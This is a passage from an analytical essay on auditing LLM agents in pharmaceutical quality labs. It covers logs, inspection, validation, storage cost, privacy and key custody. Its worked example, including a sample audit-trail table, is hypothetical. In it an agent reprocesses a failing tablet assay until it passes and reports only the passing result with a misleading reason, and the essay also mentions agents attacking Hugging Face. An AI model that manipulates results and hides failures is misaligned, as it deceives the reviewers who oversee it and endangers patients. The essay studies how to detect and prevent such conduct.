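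The approved method measures each peak until 6.80 minutes. The standard has an area of 1,000,000 and the sample 946,000, so the result is 94.6% and the tablet fails. The agent then measures the sample's peak for longer, until the result reaches 95.3%. An audit trail that met the specification might contain these entries, shortened here:

| Time (UTC) | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00:02 | Recorder | Run 417 starts. Analyst M. Osei asks the agent to report sample 12. Model version, hashes of the instructions and settings. Permission to process data, but not to delete or sign |
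| 09:01:05 | Recorder | Tool call: calculate with peak end at 6.80 min. Returned: 94.6%, limit 95.0%, fail |
| 09:01:21 | Recorder | Reasoning: "The peak has a tail after 6.80 min, so the area is too small. Extend the window." |
| 09:01:24 | Recorder | Tool call: calculate with peak end at 6.90 min. Returned: 94.9%, fail |
| 09:01:43 | Recorder | Tool call: calculate with peak end at 7.00 min. Returned: 95.3%, pass |
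| 09:02:10 | Recorder | Tool call: submit report. Result: 95.3%. Reason for change: "peak tail not fully included" |
| 09:02:11 | Instrument software | Three calculations for sample 12 under run 417. Areas 946,000, 949,000 and 953,000. Standard measured to 6.80 min each time. Raw signal unchanged |
| 09:31:15 | Quality system | M. Osei opens the report |
| 09:31:27 | Quality system | M. Osei signs the report as reviewed |

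The first entry resembles the run manifest in *A Non-Destructive Methodological Framework for Modernizing Legacy Clinical Reporting Systems* (2026), which describes software for clinical-trial data. The manifest stores the settings, the software versions, and hashes of the inputs and outputs, so that a reader can tell exactly what produced a result. An ordinary calculation repeated with the same inputs and settings gives the same result, but an agent might not, so its record also needs the steps between input and output.

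In Europe, the draft Annex 22 from PIC/S would keep an agent based on a language model out of this job altogether. A laboratory elsewhere might still use one, and its inspector could sort the questions by the evidence they need:

| Question | Evidence needed | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Had the agent received the failing result before it changed the setting? | Tool calls | Yes |
| How many settings did it try? | Tool calls | Three |
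| Did its report disclose the failures? | Tool calls | No |
| Does the sample's peak have a tail after 6.80 minutes? | The instrument's data | Yes |
| Is 95.3% a valid result? | The instrument's data for the sample and the standard | No |
| What reason did the agent give itself? | Reasoning trace | The tail of the peak |
| Was that the real reason? | None of these records is enough | Open |
| Did the analyst know about the two failures? | An interview | Open |

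### What the inspector can settle

The tool calls are enough to establish a violation, whatever the agent's motive. The FDA requires laboratories to follow a written procedure when they reprocess such data and to keep every result for review. MHRA says that repeated processing with gradually changing settings should be visible, so that reviewers can check whether anyone was steering the result towards a pass. Even if an investigation had justified rejecting the 94.6%, the FDA would expect the quality unit to receive that figure with the investigation report. The agent's report contained only the 95.3%.

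The inspector has to open the instrument's data to decide whether the tablet passed. The agent measured the sample's peak for longer but left the standard's setting unchanged. Its stated reason sounds plausible because the tail is real. When the inspector applies the longer setting to the standard as well, the standard's area rises to 1,007,000, and the result is 953,000 ÷ 1,007,000, or 94.6%. The tablet fails under either setting if the laboratory uses the same one for both peaks. The tool calls would not have revealed this, because the calculation worked as the agent had requested.

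The reasoning trace contains an explanation but can't confirm it. The agent may not have recognized that the standard needed the same treatment, or it may have been looking for any setting that would give a pass. The laboratory's other records could help distinguish these possibilities. Suppose they include 240 results with a similar tail, and the agent extended the window for 27 of the 30 that first failed (90%) but only 6 of the 210 that first passed (3%). An agent concerned only about tails should have extended it at similar rates in both groups. The difference would be strong evidence that the failing result influenced the agent's decision, although it wouldn't prove that the agent meant to deceive anyone.

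If the model is still available, the inspector could also repeat the run with the limit lowered from 95.0% to 94.0%, so that the first result would pass. If the agent then usually stopped extending the window, that would point to the same conclusion.

The hashes in the first entry let the inspector check that the instructions the laboratory hands over are the ones the agent received. If they included "avoid unnecessary investigations", whoever wrote them would be partly responsible. The inspector would still have to ask the analyst why a review took 12 seconds and whether the quality system showed the earlier results.

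### Where the comparison with drug companies fails

*Agentic AI Systems in Electrical Power Systems Engineering* (2025) proposes escalating "penalties" for agents that repeatedly break rules, such as fewer privileges, restricted API calls and closer monitoring. These can limit the damage an agent does next, but they are unlikely to deter it the way they might deter an employee, because a new run normally starts with no memory of the last one.

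Responsibility therefore has to fall on people and firms. DnXT follows Part 11's rule on signatures by not letting agents sign or approve anything. Drapeau similarly argues that a person and a model can share the work but not the signature. However, a firm could use the person who signs as a scapegoat. At 12 seconds a report, an analyst could approve 300 reports an hour. If managers set that pace, they are at least as responsible as the analyst, so the audit trail should record the reviewer's workload and what the reviewer opened.

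A fault in a model can also affect every copy at once, whereas an analyst's bad habit affects only one laboratory's results. If 200 copies process samples at ten sites, all of them may favour the sample over the standard on the same afternoon. The FDA already expects a firm that finds a data problem to investigate how far it extends. For an agent, that means finding every run with the same model version and settings, so the log must record both. An investigator who has the model and the full input can also repeat an agent's decision hundreds of times, which is impossible with an analyst.

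Validation is harder to transfer. Drapeau describes a validated state as a claim about continuity, meaning that earlier test evidence still applies because the current system is close enough to the one the firm tested. The system doesn't have to behave identically every time. Drug makers validate tests that use living cells, which vary by nature, and they rely on people, who vary even more. A hosted language model is a harder case because its provider can change the model, its standing instructions or its safety filters, and the customer may not notice.

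Drapeau suggests that firms qualify a particular person to use a particular version of a system for a particular task, and reassess if any of these changes. The model is a test from sterile manufacturing, in which staff carry out the whole filling process with a growth medium in place of the drug, so that any bacteria they let in will multiply. This tests the room and the people together. The laboratory in the example could similarly give the analyst and the agent old data files with known answers, including some like sample 12, and count how often the analyst signs a false pass.

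Such a test measures an error rate and cannot rule out errors. If the pair handled 299 independent cases without a mistake, the laboratory could be 95% confident only that their error rate was below 1%, because a pair with a 1% rate would also make no mistakes about 5% of the time (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05). In a laboratory that reports 20,000 results a year, a rate just below 1% would still mean almost 200 errors. The laboratory may also be unable to tell whether the agent is an improvement, since Drapeau observes that most organizations have never measured the error rate of the people they want to replace.

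Before measuring samples, chemists inject a standard solution several times to check that the instrument is precise enough. A laboratory could check an agent in a similar way, with an operator giving it the same few known cases each morning and recording the answers. A sudden difference in the answers would suggest an unannounced change to the model or its settings, though a small change could go unnoticed.

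Agents also produce too much text for a quality unit to review all of it before release, but review by exception could work. If the laboratory's exception report listed each result that changed from fail to pass after reprocessing, reviewers would see sample 12 without reading the rest of run 417.

### Cost, privacy and theft

Nian and colleagues argue that the expense of full logging is a reason to design records better, for example by recording selectively, rather than a reason to do without them. The full input at each step may take the most storage, because it repeats most of the previous input. In a hypothetical run of 1,000 steps that each add 2 KB of text, saving every input in full takes 2 KB × (1 + 2 + … + 1,000), or about 1 GB. The recorder could instead save each piece of text once and store each input as a list of 32-byte hashes, one for each piece. That takes 2 MB for the text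 and about 16 MB for the lists, less than 2% of the original size, and an auditor can still rebuild every input exactly.

Not every agent needs such a detailed record. MHRA expects the effort that firms put into protecting data to match the harm a failure could cause, and it asks them to justify how much detail they collect. One way to apply this to agents would be to set the minimum record by what the agent is able to do:

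| What the agent can do | Minimum record |
|---|---|
| Read public information and draft text for a person | Run number, user, model version, and a list of tool calls |
| Change data that the operator can restore | The above, with full calls and results, written by a separate recorder |
| Take actions that are hard to reverse or affect outsiders | The above, with the full input and reasoning, human approvals, and hashes held by an outside witness |

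The level should depend on the agent's access rather than its assigned task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were only assigned test problems, which might have looked low-risk. A rule based on access can still fail if the operator misjudges what the agent can reach, as OpenAI did. An operator could reduce this danger by keeping full records of every run for a few months, then deleting those of low-risk runs to save storage. But it would no longer have full records of any incident in those runs that took longer to discover.

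Nian and colleagues define auditability through minimum scores on their measures, but they give no guidance on where to set the minimums. A log that preserves 95% of the necessary details may be enough for an agent that books meeting rooms, but for the laboratory agent, the missing 5% could include the failing result.

Privacy is a more serious objection. A complete log holds customers' personal data and everything employees have asked their agents. European data-protection law requires organizations to keep no more personal data than they need, and Nian and colleagues concede that they have not worked out how to reconcile this requirement with detailed records. They mention redaction, encryption and controlled access as possibilities, but do not establish which would leave enough evidence for an audit.

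Redaction can at least preserve the proof that nobody has changed the log if the operator deletes only the data and keeps the hashes. But a plain hash offers little protection for short items. A modern graphics card can hash all ten billion ten-digit phone numbers in minutes at most, so anyone can find the one that matches. The recorder therefore has to combine each item with a long random value before hashing it, and the operator has to delete that value with the item.

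Deletion can also destroy evidence an investigation needs, such as the private information in the email case. Operators would have to keep records for a minimum period, and keep anything connected with an open complaint until it is closed. Before the records are deleted, operators could limit who reads employees' requests, so that a manager can't browse them without an incident to investigate.

A detailed log also attracts thieves, because it gathers data that would otherwise be spread across several protected systems. The recorder can reduce this risk by replacing each password or access token with a label, since an auditor needs to know which one the agent used but not its value.

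Split custody would protect the rest. The operator would encrypt the log and divide the key into three parts, any two of which could rebuild it. The operator would keep one part, a regulator would hold another, and an outside custodian would hold the third along with a copy of the encrypted log. A thief who broke into the operator's archive could not read the log with only one part of the key. If the operator refused to cooperate, the custodian and the regulator could open the log together. They could also misuse that power to read trade secrets, so each opening would have to be recorded in a log that the operator can see.

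Encryption with a divided key is impractical for records still in daily use, because the monitors and staff who check an agent's recent runs need to read them. An intruder who gained the same access could read them too.
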